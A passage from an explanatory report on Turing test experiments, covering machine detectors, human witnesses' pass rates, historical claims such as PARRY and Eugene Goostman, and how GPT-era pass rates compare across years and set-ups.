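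For conversations, the program recognised 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones, a d′ of about 0.8. The human judges in the same project reached 0.34, although they could read whole conversations and the program saw one sentence at a time. For picture captions, the program recognised 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones without seeing the pictures. Human judges saw the pictures and recognised 67% and 46%.

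The program evidently used different clues from people, since BlenderBot, the chatbot that people found hardest to recognise, was the easiest for the program. Zhang and colleagues checked sentence length, punctuation and word frequency, but no single feature separated humans from machines across the tasks.

Most of the program's advantage in conversations came from training on many labelled examples, while most of the human judges had received none. When the researchers gave the program only as many examples as people received in the feedback experiment, the two did about equally well on conversations, and people did better on captions. The program also had trouble with unfamiliar machines. When the researchers left a chatbot out of the training examples, the program recognised its sentences slightly less well than people recognised machines in full conversations. In practice, a detector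 will often have to recognise models that did not exist when its developers trained it.

A general-purpose chatbot needs less preparation. ChatGPT did poorly when Zhang and colleagues asked it, without giving an example, whether the speakers in a conversation were humans or machines. After seeing one labelled example, it recognised 59% of the humans and 56% of the machines, about the same overall accuracy as the human judges.

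All these programs read conversations that others had already held. A program that conducts a Turing test must also choose questions that reveal differences between the human and the machine. The language models that tried this in the Paris experiment nearly always failed to recognise the machine.

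## The human witness and why a machine can score above 50 per cent

In a three-party game, a machine wins only when the interrogator picks it over the human witness. In the five-minute experiments of 2026, interrogators picked the human witness in 53% of all games, but in just under 80% of games against GPT-4o and 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona. The software paired each interrogator with a human witness before it chose a machine, so the human witnesses were similar in both sets of games. Duller or more secretive human witnesses would have raised every machine's win rate.

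### What the human witnesses had to do

The rules that Jones and Bergen reproduce in their 2025 preprint gave human witnesses only one line about their task, which was to convince the interrogator that they were human. The models received the same line as part of a much longer prompt. Neither witness could see the other's conversation, so the human could not point out the model's mistakes.

People also had little to gain. Prolific workers earned a flat fee and students earned course credit, whether or not anyone recognised them as human. In the Finnish test described by Segersven and Henttonen, each participant answered one person's questions while questioning somebody else on the same screen. The only payment was a chance to win one of four €50 gift cards.

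### Why people fail two-party tests

A two-party test shows more directly how often interrogators recognise people, because no machine competes for the same vote. These are the human rates in the three largest live tests:

| Test | Human witnesses | Length | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?", 2023 | players of an online game | 2 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | unpaid visitors to a website | up to 5 minutes | 66% of 793 games |
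| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Prolific workers on a flat fee | up to 5 minutes | 67% of 101 games |

The set-ups differ too much to rank the three rates. In "Human or Not?", for example, the players judged each other, so they spent part of their two minutes arguing that they were human. But in all three tests, interrogators mistook at least a quarter of the real people for machines.

Jones and Bergen suspect that interrogators mistake more people for machines when a good machine could have given the same sensible reply. The bell curves used earlier to convert two-party results show the size of the effect. An interrogator who leans towards neither answer recognises a share Φ(d′/2) of the human witnesses. That share is 98% at a d′ of 4, which a hopeless machine might produce, and 57% at GPT-4's d′ of 0.34. The actual figure in 2024 was 67% because interrogators leaned towards answering "human".

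Interrogators who questioned a person in that experiment did not see a machine, so their suspicions must have come from expectations they already had. Some of their reasons would make little sense if they had expected a crude chatbot. Across the games with people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the most common reasons for a verdict of "AI" were that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or had no personality. Interrogators who were more confident about a human witness were less often right.

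*Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, offers some indirect support. It reports that no speech system passed, and that listeners judged real human dialogues to be human as much as 87% of the time in English, as one would expect when machines are still easy to recognise. But the figure for Chinese was only 70%, and a voice carries clues that typed text does not.

This evidence does not show that human witnesses' pass rates have fallen as machines have improved. All three live tests took place after ChatGPT appeared, and the rate did not drop between 2023 and 2024. Other factors also affected the rate. In the 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen found that players tended to answer "AI", perhaps because they assumed that few people were online or hated the thought of being fooled. Some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Players also became better at recognising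 people as they played more games (p = 0.012), so meeting good imitations does not always make people more suspicious of humans.

### Why a machine can beat the people it imitates

In the 2026 paper, Jones and Bergen propose an explanation for why GPT-4.5 scored 73%, when a perfect copy of a person would score 50%. Interrogators can't observe whether a witness is human. They can only compare its messages with their ideas of how people and AIs chat, either of which may be wrong. A machine can therefore win by being closer than a real person is to the popular idea of a person, or further from the popular idea of an AI.

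The two comparisons help to explain why ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o. Without a persona, GPT-4o writes fluently but in the way people expect an AI to write. ELIZA imitates a person poorly, but it is also nothing like a modern chatbot, since it is neither wordy nor helpful. In 2023 some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. The persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 an advantage in both comparisons.

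Some of the people who chose ELIZA as the human gave their reasons. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another called it sarcastic. A third was completely certain that it was a typical confused person with nothing to talk about. A fourth was much less sure, but noticed that the other witness, who was the human, was trying to help, while ELIZA was not, "which AI doesn't know how to do". These interrogators reasoned from a theory of AI that was roughly right for ChatGPT but wrong for ELIZA. ELIZA won only 31 games in the five-minute experiments, and these few explanations cannot show how many of those wins came about in this way.

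The verdicts on GPT-4.5 are similar. In one game an interrogator chose GPT-4.5 (A) over a real person (B) with 87% confidence and explained, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes."

The 2023 experiment provides better evidence, because Jones and Bergen sorted interrogators' reasons by type of witness. Interrogators who took a machine for a person often mentioned its informal tone, such as slang and abbreviations. Those who correctly recognised a person rarely mentioned informal tone, and more often mentioned a believable life story. The machines were instructed to be informal, and they seem to have matched interrogators' idea of how people type better than the real people did.

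One weakness of this account is that it can explain almost any verdict after the fact. In another game, an interrogator chose ELIZA because "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", apparently referring to the human witness. So rudeness made ELIZA seem human to one interrogator and made a person seem like a machine to another. To test the account, researchers would have to measure expectations separately, for example by asking one group of people to rate how typical messages are of humans and of AI, then checking whether those ratings predict a second group's verdicts.

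#### How convincing GPT-4.5 would have to be

People presumably differ in how human they seem, so a machine need not be superhuman to win more than 50% of its games. If nothing else affected the verdict, a machine that won 73% of its games would seem more human than 73% of people. But luck, such as which questions the interrogator happens to ask, also affects the verdict and pulls win rates towards 50%. If luck and lasting differences between people contribute equally to an interrogator's impression of a witness, and both follow bell curves, GPT-4.5 would have to seem more human than about 85% of people to win 73% of its games.

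The assumption of equal shares is only for illustration, and researchers could replace it with an estimate from the published transcripts. Most participants served as the human witness several times, so researchers could adjust for the machines each person faced and check whether the same people kept losing.

### Other explanations

#### Human witnesses who did not try

The human witnesses may have lost because they made no effort. Jones and Bergen warned that their unpaid witnesses in 2023 may have had little motivation, and that the results may therefore have underestimated human performance. In 2024, an interrogator was 100% confident that a real person was an AI because the witness replied slowly and would not say where they grew up, and a more willing witness might have been judged human.

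Paying people does not seem to have helped much. The human rate was almost the same in 2024 as in 2023, although the Prolific workers received $2.50 for a task of about ten minutes. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and the workers received a flat fee whether or not they were recognised as human.

A stronger argument comes from the 2026 experiments, in which the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points. The human witnesses came from the same groups and had the same reasons to try or not to try, with or without the persona, so lack of effort cannot explain that gain. Lack of effort could still have raised the win rate in both conditions. If more determined witnesses had reduced the 73% to 55%, the model would still have passed, but the expectation account would have only 5 points above 50% left to explain.

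#### A persona that only the machine received

Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also received the persona instructions. If so, the advantage would come from the instructions rather than the model. This is compatible with the expectation account, because the persona would still succeed by fitting interrogators' idea of a human.

Comparing the two groups of participants gives a rough check on whether the model's advantage came only from seeming young. The Prolific workers were 39 years old on average, while the students were about 21, already close to the character's age, so such an advantage should have disappeared among the students. GPT-4.5 still won most of its games against them. LLaMa did much worse against the students than against the Prolific workers, so it remains possible that resembling the persona helps human witnesses. However,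 the interrogators also differed between the groups, and a real 21-year-old psychology student may not type at all like the character.

#### People who write too carefully

Human witnesses may also have lost because they wrote more formally than they would to a friend. The Finnish experiment supports this most clearly, because written and colloquial Finnish differ greatly. Segersven and Henttonen asked participants for a verdict and a reason after every answer, and classified 178 of these judgements by the kind of evidence used. On their scale, where guessing scores 0, judgements based on language scored −0.35. Judgements based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those based on what language models can and cannot do scored 0.29.

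When participants relied on language, they most often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. One cited a missing comma and a casual word form. Half the participants began with language, although it misled them more than any other kind of evidence. The software prompted the model to write about as many words as the human had, so the length of the answers was not the problem. The classification is approximate, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the judgements.

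Careful writing is one way a real person can fail to match the popular idea of a person, so this explanation adds a detail to the expectation account. It also suggests that the machine's advantage depends on the setting. People may write more correctly in a university experiment than in a group chat, and a machine that imitates a group chat would then look more natural than they do. Researchers could test this on the existing English transcripts by counting full stops and apostrophes in the human witnesses' messages and checking whether the tidier writers lost more often.

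### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Two experiments have come close to the necessary test. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* describes a three-party test in which the interrogator and the human witness each earned a $0.50 bonus, on top of a $0.50 base payment, if the interrogator identified both witnesses correctly. The bonus gave the human witness a reason to be recognised as human, but it also gave the interrogator a reason to be careful, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a more motivated witness.

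The other experiment, reported in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), was a "Personal Imitation Game" played by friends and colleagues of one of the researchers. In one version, a friend and a language model both pretended to be the researcher, and an interrogator who knew the researcher had to pick the real one. Interrogators picked the model in 7 of 10 rounds. When the model competed with the actual researcher, they picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds.

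The first result is similar to GPT-4.5's 73%, even though the human was also playing a part. But with only ten rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and Wellyanto and colleagues do not claim that the result differs from chance. The model could also draw on ten years of the researcher's private messages, while the friends had only their memories. In separate games without a machine, the researchers paid the person being imitated $5 for each correct identification, but they had no unpaid group for comparison.

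A direct test would randomly assign human witnesses to four groups. Half would receive the usual one-line instruction and half the full persona prompt. Within each half, some would earn a flat fee and others a bonus whenever the interrogator recognised them as human. All would compete against the same model, which would use the persona prompt, and the interrogators' pay would stay the same.

If lack of effort explains the high win rate, the bonus should lower it under either set of instructions. If the character and its writing style explain it, the persona prompt should bring the rate close to 50% even without a bonus. If neither changes the rate, the model must be doing something that people cannot easily do on request, although people may also be bad at following a page of instructions while chatting. A fifth group, told only to write as casually as they would to a friend, would show whether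 formality alone explains the high rate.

The main comparisons would need about 400 games in total, roughly the size of the 15-minute replication. Each comparison needs about 200 games on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 73% to 60%, and every game in the four groups counts towards both comparisons. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, and using GPT-5 would leave a smaller excess over 50% to explain because its win rate is lower.

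## Passes announced before large language models

Decades before GPT-4.5, researchers and contest organisers reported passes for programs that relied on little more than stored phrases and rules for choosing among them. The four best-known results from conversational tests are less impressive than they look, given who the judges were and what they were judging.

| Machine | Who gave the verdicts | Conversation | Verdicts on the machine | Machine judged human | Humans judged human |
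|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARRY, 1972 | psychiatrists and computer scientists | transcripts only | 108 | 51% | 49% |
| Weintraub's program, 1991 | members of the public | about 7 minutes on one topic | 10 | 50% | 70% for one of two people |
| Cleverbot, 2011 | 30 volunteers and an audience | 4 minutes, which most voters only watched | part of 1,334 votes | 59% | 63% |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | a mixed group, including experts | 5 minutes shared with a human witness | 30 | 20%, or 33% with "unsure" | 77% |

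The rates cannot be ranked against one another. For example, the PARRY judges had to choose between two transcripts, while Goostman's interrogators could call both witnesses human.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY to simulate a patient with paranoia. The program searched each message for phrases it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral (Colby and Hilf, 1972, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...?*). It then adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. For instance, it treated a question about the patient's sex life as an insult and raised the anger level. PARRY chose its reply from ready-made sentences that suited the current levels.

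Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. According to Colby's draft chapter on these tests, *Validation* (1974), a team member corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors before PARRY received their messages. The human interviews came from only three patients, one of whom took part six times.

Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. When Colby and Hilf repeated the test with 100 computer scientists, 32 of the 67 who replied were right, so both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing.

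History of Information, a reference website, reports that 33 psychiatrists identified the patients correctly 48% of the time. In Colby's account, it was the computer scientists who scored 48%, and the 33 psychiatrists only rated how paranoid each patient seemed, without knowing that a computer was involved.

The judges who gave these verdicts could not ask questions, and the psychiatrists who conducted the interviews had no reason to test whether they were talking to a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

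They also ran a check that later contests left out. They built a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed, and sent transcripts of it to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered, 34 correctly identified the program, so the random version passed too. *Validation* concludes that the test was weak. Recent experiments use ELIZA for a similar check, but here the judges could not reliably identify the program.

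When other psychiatrists rated the replies in the transcripts on scales, they found PARRY more bizarre and more disordered in its thinking than the patients, and the random version even more so. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, therefore recommended such ratings over asking judges which patient was the machine, a question they considered too coarse to help anyone improve a model.

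### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner founded an annual contest that first took place in Boston in November 1991. Shieber, who was one of the referees, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers believed that no program could pass in an open conversation, so they restricted each witness to a single topic and forbade the interrogators to use "trickery or guile". They used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten interrogators with no special knowledge of computing.

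Equipment failures removed two of the four human witnesses and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven. Each interrogator then ranked the two people and six programs from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

Five of the ten judges classified Joseph Weintraub's program as human. With so few verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The other five programs together received three "human" verdicts out of 50, and both human participants had better average ranks than any program.

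Three interrogators took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a machine. At least one of them thought that no human would know so much about the subject. (Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two such mistakes about the human witnesses, not three.)

Weintraub's program succeeded largely because of its topic, "whimsical conversation", which is a style more than a subject. The program often repeated an interrogator's sentence with the pronouns swapped, sometimes wrongly, or changed the subject without warning. Such replies would have exposed a program that claimed to discuss wine, but they count as whimsy. Shieber calls the strategy "PARRY's finesse", because paranoia had excused PARRY's irrelevant answers in the same way. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had mocked the PARRY result by proposing to model infantile autism with a typewriter that had no computer attached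 and so would never respond.

The ban on trickery also protected the program. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules did not allow.

Shieber also questions the scoring. The organisers had told interrogators that at least two witnesses were human, and after the equipment failures exactly two were. Anyone who judged a person to be a machine therefore had to judge a program to be human to meet the quota. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two errors, and that three of the five interrogators who accepted Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one of the people. The quota may explain one or two of the five verdicts, but some interrogators did find the program more human than a human witness.

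Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who chaired the prize committee, threatened legal action on the committee's behalf, and Weintraub stopped.

Shieber's larger objection is that an annual prize for a task far beyond current technology rewards tricks. He imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest, and everyone spends the next year building bigger springs. A judge of that contest would see no progress for centuries, even while the science that eventually led to flight was advancing.

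The contest dropped its topic limits in the mid-1990s, but a well-chosen character could still hide a program's limitations, as a well-chosen topic had. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, narrowly beat an Australian entry that played a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and asking for help over the internet. In 2008 a chatbot named Elbot deceived three of twelve interrogators, one short of the 30% mark. The contest ended without awarding either of its larger prizes for a program that nobody could tell from a person.

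### Two contests that also scored the humans

In September 2011 the chatbot Cleverbot, which reuses what people have typed to it, took part in a test at the Techniche festival in Guwahati, India. Thirty volunteers typed with an unknown partner for four minutes. Half were paired with Cleverbot and half with a person, while an audience followed on large screens. The volunteers and the audience cast 1,334 votes, rating Cleverbot 59.3% human and the people 63.3% human.

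Cleverbot's result is more informative than most from its time because it includes a score for the human participants. Cleverbot passed by the 30% and 50% thresholds but fell just short of the human rate. If the percentages are shares of yes-or-no verdicts, which is unclear from the reports, d′ is only about 0.1. That would make Cleverbot harder to tell from a person than GPT-4 was in 2024, when d′ was 0.34.

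The format explains the result better than the chatbot's quality does. Most voters watched someone else's conversation, so they could not ask questions to test their suspicions. The 1,334 votes covered only 30 conversations, so one awkward human or one lucky run of replies could have shifted dozens of votes at once. In a three-party test in London in 2014, every interrogator asked the questions, and only 2 of 30 failed to identify Cleverbot as a machine.

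In the 2012 BotPrize contest, judges played the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004 against people and programs, with chat switched off, and decided which opponents were human. They judged two programs to be human about 52% of the time, compared with an average of 41.4% for the human players.

The people in that contest were trying to win the game and had no reason to try to seem human, and their efficient play may have looked mechanical. Of the two winning programs, one drew on earlier observations of human players and the other mimicked its opponents, so judges may have seen their own style reflected. As with GPT-4.5's 73%, the machines seem to have matched the judges' expectations better than the people did.

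### Eugene Goostman

Three programmers, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, began developing Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. The character is a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, who has a guinea pig. Veselov thought the age ideal because a 13-year-old knows some things but cannot be expected to know everything. Mistakes in English are also plausible because the boy is foreign.

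In June 2012 Goostman won a contest at Bletchley Park by convincing 29% of the interrogators that it was human. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014), a blog post by one of the organisers, gives the figure as 29.17%. The contest had 30 interrogators, but no whole number out of 30 comes to 29.17%. The smallest total that gives this percentage is 24 verdicts, with seven in Goostman's favour. If that was the count, an eighth favourable verdict out of 24 would have taken Goostman to 33%, past the 30% mark two years before the 2014 contest.

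#### The Royal Society test

Goostman's pass came in a test held at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised the test, which involved five chatbots, 30 interrogators and 30 human witnesses. The interrogators included teenagers, journalists, computer scientists and a member of the House of Lords. Each interrogator played five five-minute games, one with each chatbot, so Goostman received 30 verdicts. In each game, the interrogator chatted with the chatbot and a different human witness at the same time, with the two conversations side by side on the screen.

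Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that they told the interrogators each pair contained one human and one machine. They also mentioned that some of the human witnesses might be children, which can only have helped a program posing as a 13-year-old. The human witnesses were unpaid and were told to be themselves and to keep their identities private.

The score sheet did not ask which witness was the human. It asked for a separate verdict on each of the two, and "unsure" was one of the options. Shah's blog post says that a third of the interrogators scored Goostman as a human. The later paper contradicts this. Its descriptions of the individual games give the following counts:

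| Verdict on Goostman | Human witness judged human | Unsure about the human witness | Human witness judged a machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 2 | 5 | 30 |

Only six interrogators judged Goostman to be human. The announced 33% also includes the four who were unsure. Goostman's pass rate in the usual sense was 20%, compared with 77% for the people in the same games.

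Four of the six also called the real person human, although they knew that one of the two was a machine. An interrogator took Goostman for the human and the human for the machine in only two of the 30 games.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how often Goostman would have won if the interrogators had been forced to choose between it and the person. They rated the person as more human in 20 games and Goostman in 3, and gave both the same verdict in 7. If the ties had split evenly, Goostman would have won about 22% of the games. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 23% of its five-minute games in 2026. The comparison is rough because the interrogators were different people twelve years apart, but the 2014 verdicts provide no evidence that Goostman was much more convincing than ELIZA.

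#### How much thirty verdicts can show

Even the organisers' count of 10 out of 30 has a 95% interval of about 19% to 51% by the Wilson method, which suits small samples better than the simple formula used earlier. For 6 out of 30, the interval is about 9% to 37%. If interrogators in general failed to identify Goostman as a machine only a quarter of the time, about one in five contests with 30 interrogators would still produce ten or more failures.

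Five chatbots also had a chance to pass. By the organisers' count, their rates were 33%, 27%, 20%, 13% and 7%, which average 20%. If all five were equally good, with a true rate of 20%, at least one would exceed the 30% mark about 27% of the time. The differences among the five are not quite statistically significant (p is about 0.08), so luck could be a large part of why any chatbot passed.

#### How Goostman talked

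Warwick and Shah print all ten conversations in which the interrogator did not identify the program. Goostman sent only four to nine messages in each, with a median of six.

In all ten conversations, Goostman asked where the interrogator was from or lived, often right after failing to answer a question. Each interrogator met Goostman only once, so they couldn't notice that it asked everyone the same thing. Warwick and Shah credit its success to these stock questions, along with the character and the occasional spelling error. The human witnesses tended to answer briefly and wait for the next question, and Warwick and Shah call several of their conversations dull.

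Critics often overstate how directly the character helped Goostman pass. It mentioned its age or its country in only four of the ten conversations. But four of the six interrogators who judged it human also marked it as a non-native speaker of English, so they had a reason to excuse its odd sentences even if it never mentioned Ukraine. One of the six was a robotics expert.

#### The case for the pass

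The organisers had reasons for calling this a first. Their interrogators could raise any subject, unlike those in Boston in 1991. The interrogators also compared the program with a person at the same time, a format Warwick and Shah had found harder for machines than a two-party test. Independent adjudicators checked the scores. On the pass mark, Turing had written of the chance of a "right identification", which an interrogator who is unsure has not made.

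Warwick and Shah describe their count as strict. They left out three games in which the interrogator recognised Goostman but failed to recognise the person. Including those would have given 13 out of 30, or 43%.

The argument about wording is reasonable, but it depends on a score sheet that Turing's game does not have. His interrogator must say which witness is which, so an unsure interrogator has to guess, and about half of those guesses would be right. The same objection applies to the 43%, which also includes games where the interrogator had already identified the machine.

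#### The case against it

Critics objected to the 30% pass mark, which came from Turing's forecast, and to the Goostman character. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Goostman's constant deflection becomes obvious to anyone who knows how such programs work. Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, thought the announcement devalued real research by making the AI of science fiction seem close. Others pointed out that Weintraub's program and Cleverbot had already exceeded 30%, so Goostman was not the first to pass even by the organisers' standard. Warwick replied that a true Turing test does not fix the topics in advance, which is a stronger argument against Weintraub's 1991 result than against Cleverbot's.

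The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman a few simple questions. It failed to say whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs. Questions like these would probably have exposed it at the Royal Society, but in the ten printed conversations the interrogators mostly made small talk about the weather, jobs and hobbies. Aaronson already knew he was talking to a program, so his conversation shows Goostman's limitations but not how often an unprepared person would recognize it as a program.

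The claim became more modest over time. The 2015 paper still calls Goostman the first machine to pass, but it leaves readers to decide whether the replies come from a thinking machine. The organisers' side later qualified the 2014 achievement on Cambridge University Press's Cambridge Blog with the words "not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

### What the early rates measured

The early pass rates mostly reflect how willing people were to excuse strange replies, and how much the test discouraged or prevented them from checking. People could attribute such replies to illness in PARRY's case, to whimsy in the case of Weintraub's program, and to youth and a foreign language in Goostman's. PARRY's judges and most of Cleverbot's voters could not ask any questions, and the 1991 interrogators could not ask trick questions.

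Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments removed several of these faults. Interrogators had to pick one witness and could ask about any subject. With its persona, GPT-4.5 played more than eight times as many games as Goostman, and the researchers set the rule for a pass beforehand instead of announcing the best of five entrants. ELIZA's low win rate ruled out the problem that the random version of PARRY had revealed.

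As in the old contests, the interrogators were mostly laypeople making small talk for five minutes, at least until the 15-minute replication, and the human witnesses gained nothing by being recognised as human. GPT-4.5, like Goostman, played a teenager who did not know very much. Goostman lost most of its games despite this character, whereas GPT-4.5 did so only when it played without one.

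## How pass rates have changed over time

In 2014, interrogators judged Eugene Goostman to be human in 20% of its games, and in 2025 they picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73%. Machines clearly do better than they used to, but it is much harder to tell whether they improved steadily or suddenly, because the format, the instructions or the interrogators changed along with the machine in almost every test.

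### The results by year

The table gives the year in which each result first appeared. The last row concerns recorded speech, and all the others concern typed conversation.

| Year | Machine | Format and length | Instructions | Who judged | Judged human | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Eugene Goostman | three-party with "unsure" allowed, 5 min | built-in character, aged 13 | mixed group | 20% of 30 | 77% |
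| 2023 | several models ("Human or Not?") | two-party, 2 min | many characters | online players | 40% | 73% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | two-party, up to 5 min | Dragon persona | website visitors | 50% of 855 | 66% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | two-party, up to 5 min | Dragon persona | website visitors | 14% of 28 | 66% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | two-party, 5 min | Dragon, lightly edited | Prolific workers | 54% of 100 | 67% |
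| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | two-party, 5 min | Dragon, lightly edited | Prolific workers | 50% of about 100 | 67% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | two-party, 5 min | same as in 2024 | students | 77% of 63 | 71% |
| 2025 | GPT-4-Turbo | three-party, no limit | student who writes formally | university members in a laboratory | 3% of 37 | 57% for men posing as women |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | three-party, up to 5 min | 19-year-old persona | students; Prolific workers | 69% of 107; 76% of 147 | rival witness, so 50% is parity |
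| 2025 | LLaMa-3.1-405B | three-party, up to 5 min | 19-year-old persona | students; Prolific workers | 45% of 108; 65% of 139 | as above |
| 2026 | GPT-5 | three-party, 15 min | 19-year-old persona | Prolific workers | 59% of 150 | as above |
| 2026 | LLaMa-3.1-405B | three-party, 15 min | 19-year-old persona | Prolific workers | 56% of 151 | as above |
| 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2 | three-party in Finnish, no limit | persona written by the model | Finnish volunteers | 48% of 33 clear verdicts | as above |
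| 2026 | nine speech systems | recordings of 20 to 60 seconds | various roles | online players | 7% to 31% | 87% English, 70% Chinese |

The pass rates show no trend when read from top to bottom. GPT-4 scored 54%, but GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, scored 3%, and the newest model in the typed tests did worse than GPT-4.5. Most of this variation comes from differences in how the tests were set up.

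### Two-party tests from one laboratory

Jones and Bergen ran three of the two-party tests with nearly the same prompt and a five-minute limit. GPT-4 passed in 50% of its games in 2023 and 54% in 2024, a difference chance could easily produce. When they repeated the 2024 experiment with undergraduates and GPT-4o, the pass rate was 77%, and the students judged real people to be human 71% of the time.

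That human rate allows GPT-4o's result to be converted to the three-party format with the formula used for GPT-4. The d′ is z(71%) − z(77%), or about −0.19, which is negative because judges took GPT-4o for a human more often than they did the actual humans. GPT-4o would win about 55% of three-party games, compared with 38% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40% in 2024 by the same calculation.

The pass rate hardly changed between the first two tests, which used the same model, and rose by about 15 points when the model changed. The participants also changed, from Prolific workers to students. That probably did not help GPT-4o, since in the later three-party experiments students recognised every machine more often than Prolific workers did. However, with only 63 games, GPT-4o's lead over the human witnesses could be due to chance.

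### Three-party tests

Pass rates in three-party tests seem to have jumped suddenly. Jones and Bergen note that interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time in this format, though the figure was exactly 90% in Restrepo Echavarría's ten games. Interrogators later mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games.

GPT-4-Turbo's 3% pass rate cannot be used as the start of a trend that ends with GPT-4.5, because the older models were tested under other researchers' conditions and with very different prompts.

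The five-minute experiments allow a fairer comparison because GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both played with the plain prompt against the same groups of people. GPT-4o won 27 of 125 games (21.6%) and GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 (35.5%). The difference of about 14 points is statistically significant (p is about 0.01) and appears in both groups, but it is much smaller than the apparent rise from under 10% to 73%.

Even in this comparison, performance does not closely follow release date. LLaMa-3.1-405B came out in July 2024, seven months before GPT-4.5, and did just as well with the plain prompt.

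### The same test for GPT-4 and GPT-5

The largest comparison of two model generations used written answers instead of conversation. *Beyond pass or fail* reports two series of experiments with more than 3,800 participants in total. Participants read short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each story was followed by one answer from a person and one from a model, and participants had to identify either the human answer or the machine's.

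When people had to find the human answer, their d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. When they had to find the machine's answer, it was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. The figures for finding the human mean that people mistook GPT-4's answer for the human one in 22% to 29% of pairs, and GPT-5's in 42% to 45%, depending on which of two conventions the paper uses to calculate d′ in a forced choice.

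The researchers also trained a statistical program to sort the answers by features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It was 98% accurate for GPT-4 and still 93% accurate for GPT-5. People had relied on the conspicuous length of GPT-4's answers. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, which left clues that people used less well, such as dense punctuation.

The two series are better evidence of progress between generations than the live tests, because the stories and the task stayed the same. However, different people took part in each series, and nobody could ask a follow-up question.

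### ELIZA as a fixed point

Interrogators and procedures may also have changed, and comparing ELIZA's results across experiments is one way to check. Jones and Bergen used a Python version of ELIZA, based on the DOCTOR script, in all their main experiments. The program cannot improve, so any change in its results must come from the people, the set-up or chance. The d′ values in this table are calculated from the pass rates.

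| First reported | Set-up | ELIZA's rate | Games | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | two-party, website visitors | 22% | 171 | 1.18 |
| 2024 | two-party, Prolific workers | 22% | about 100 | 1.21 |
| 2025 | three-party, students | 18% | 60 | 1.28 |
| 2025 | three-party, Prolific workers | 27% | 73 | 0.85 |
| 2026 | three-party, Prolific workers, 15 min | 17% | 95 | 1.36 |

The five values of d′ differ no more than expected by chance, so there is no evidence that people became better or worse at recognising ELIZA over these years. But each value has a margin of error between about 0.2 and 0.5, which could hide a moderate change. A change of 0.4 in d′ would move the pass rate of an evenly matched machine from 50% to about 61% or 39%, depending on the direction.

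Easier conditions cannot fully explain the rise in pass rate from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Among Prolific workers, d′ fell by 1.32, from 0.34 for GPT-4 in 2024 to −0.98 for GPT-4.5 with the persona. ELIZA's d′ fell by 0.36 between the same two experiments. If ELIZA's fall was real and easier conditions affected every machine equally, they account for about a quarter of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the rest must come from the model and its new prompt.

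ELIZA is a poor baseline for measuring whether people are getting better at recognising current chatbots, because they may learn how those chatbots write without getting any better at recognising a program from the 1960s. They may even get worse at recognising ELIZA, since some interrogators judged it to be human because it was so unlike a modern AI. A language model that never changes would be a better baseline. Researchers can download Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and run the same model again in later years, which they can no longer do with GPT-4.5.

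### GPT-3.5's unexplained rise

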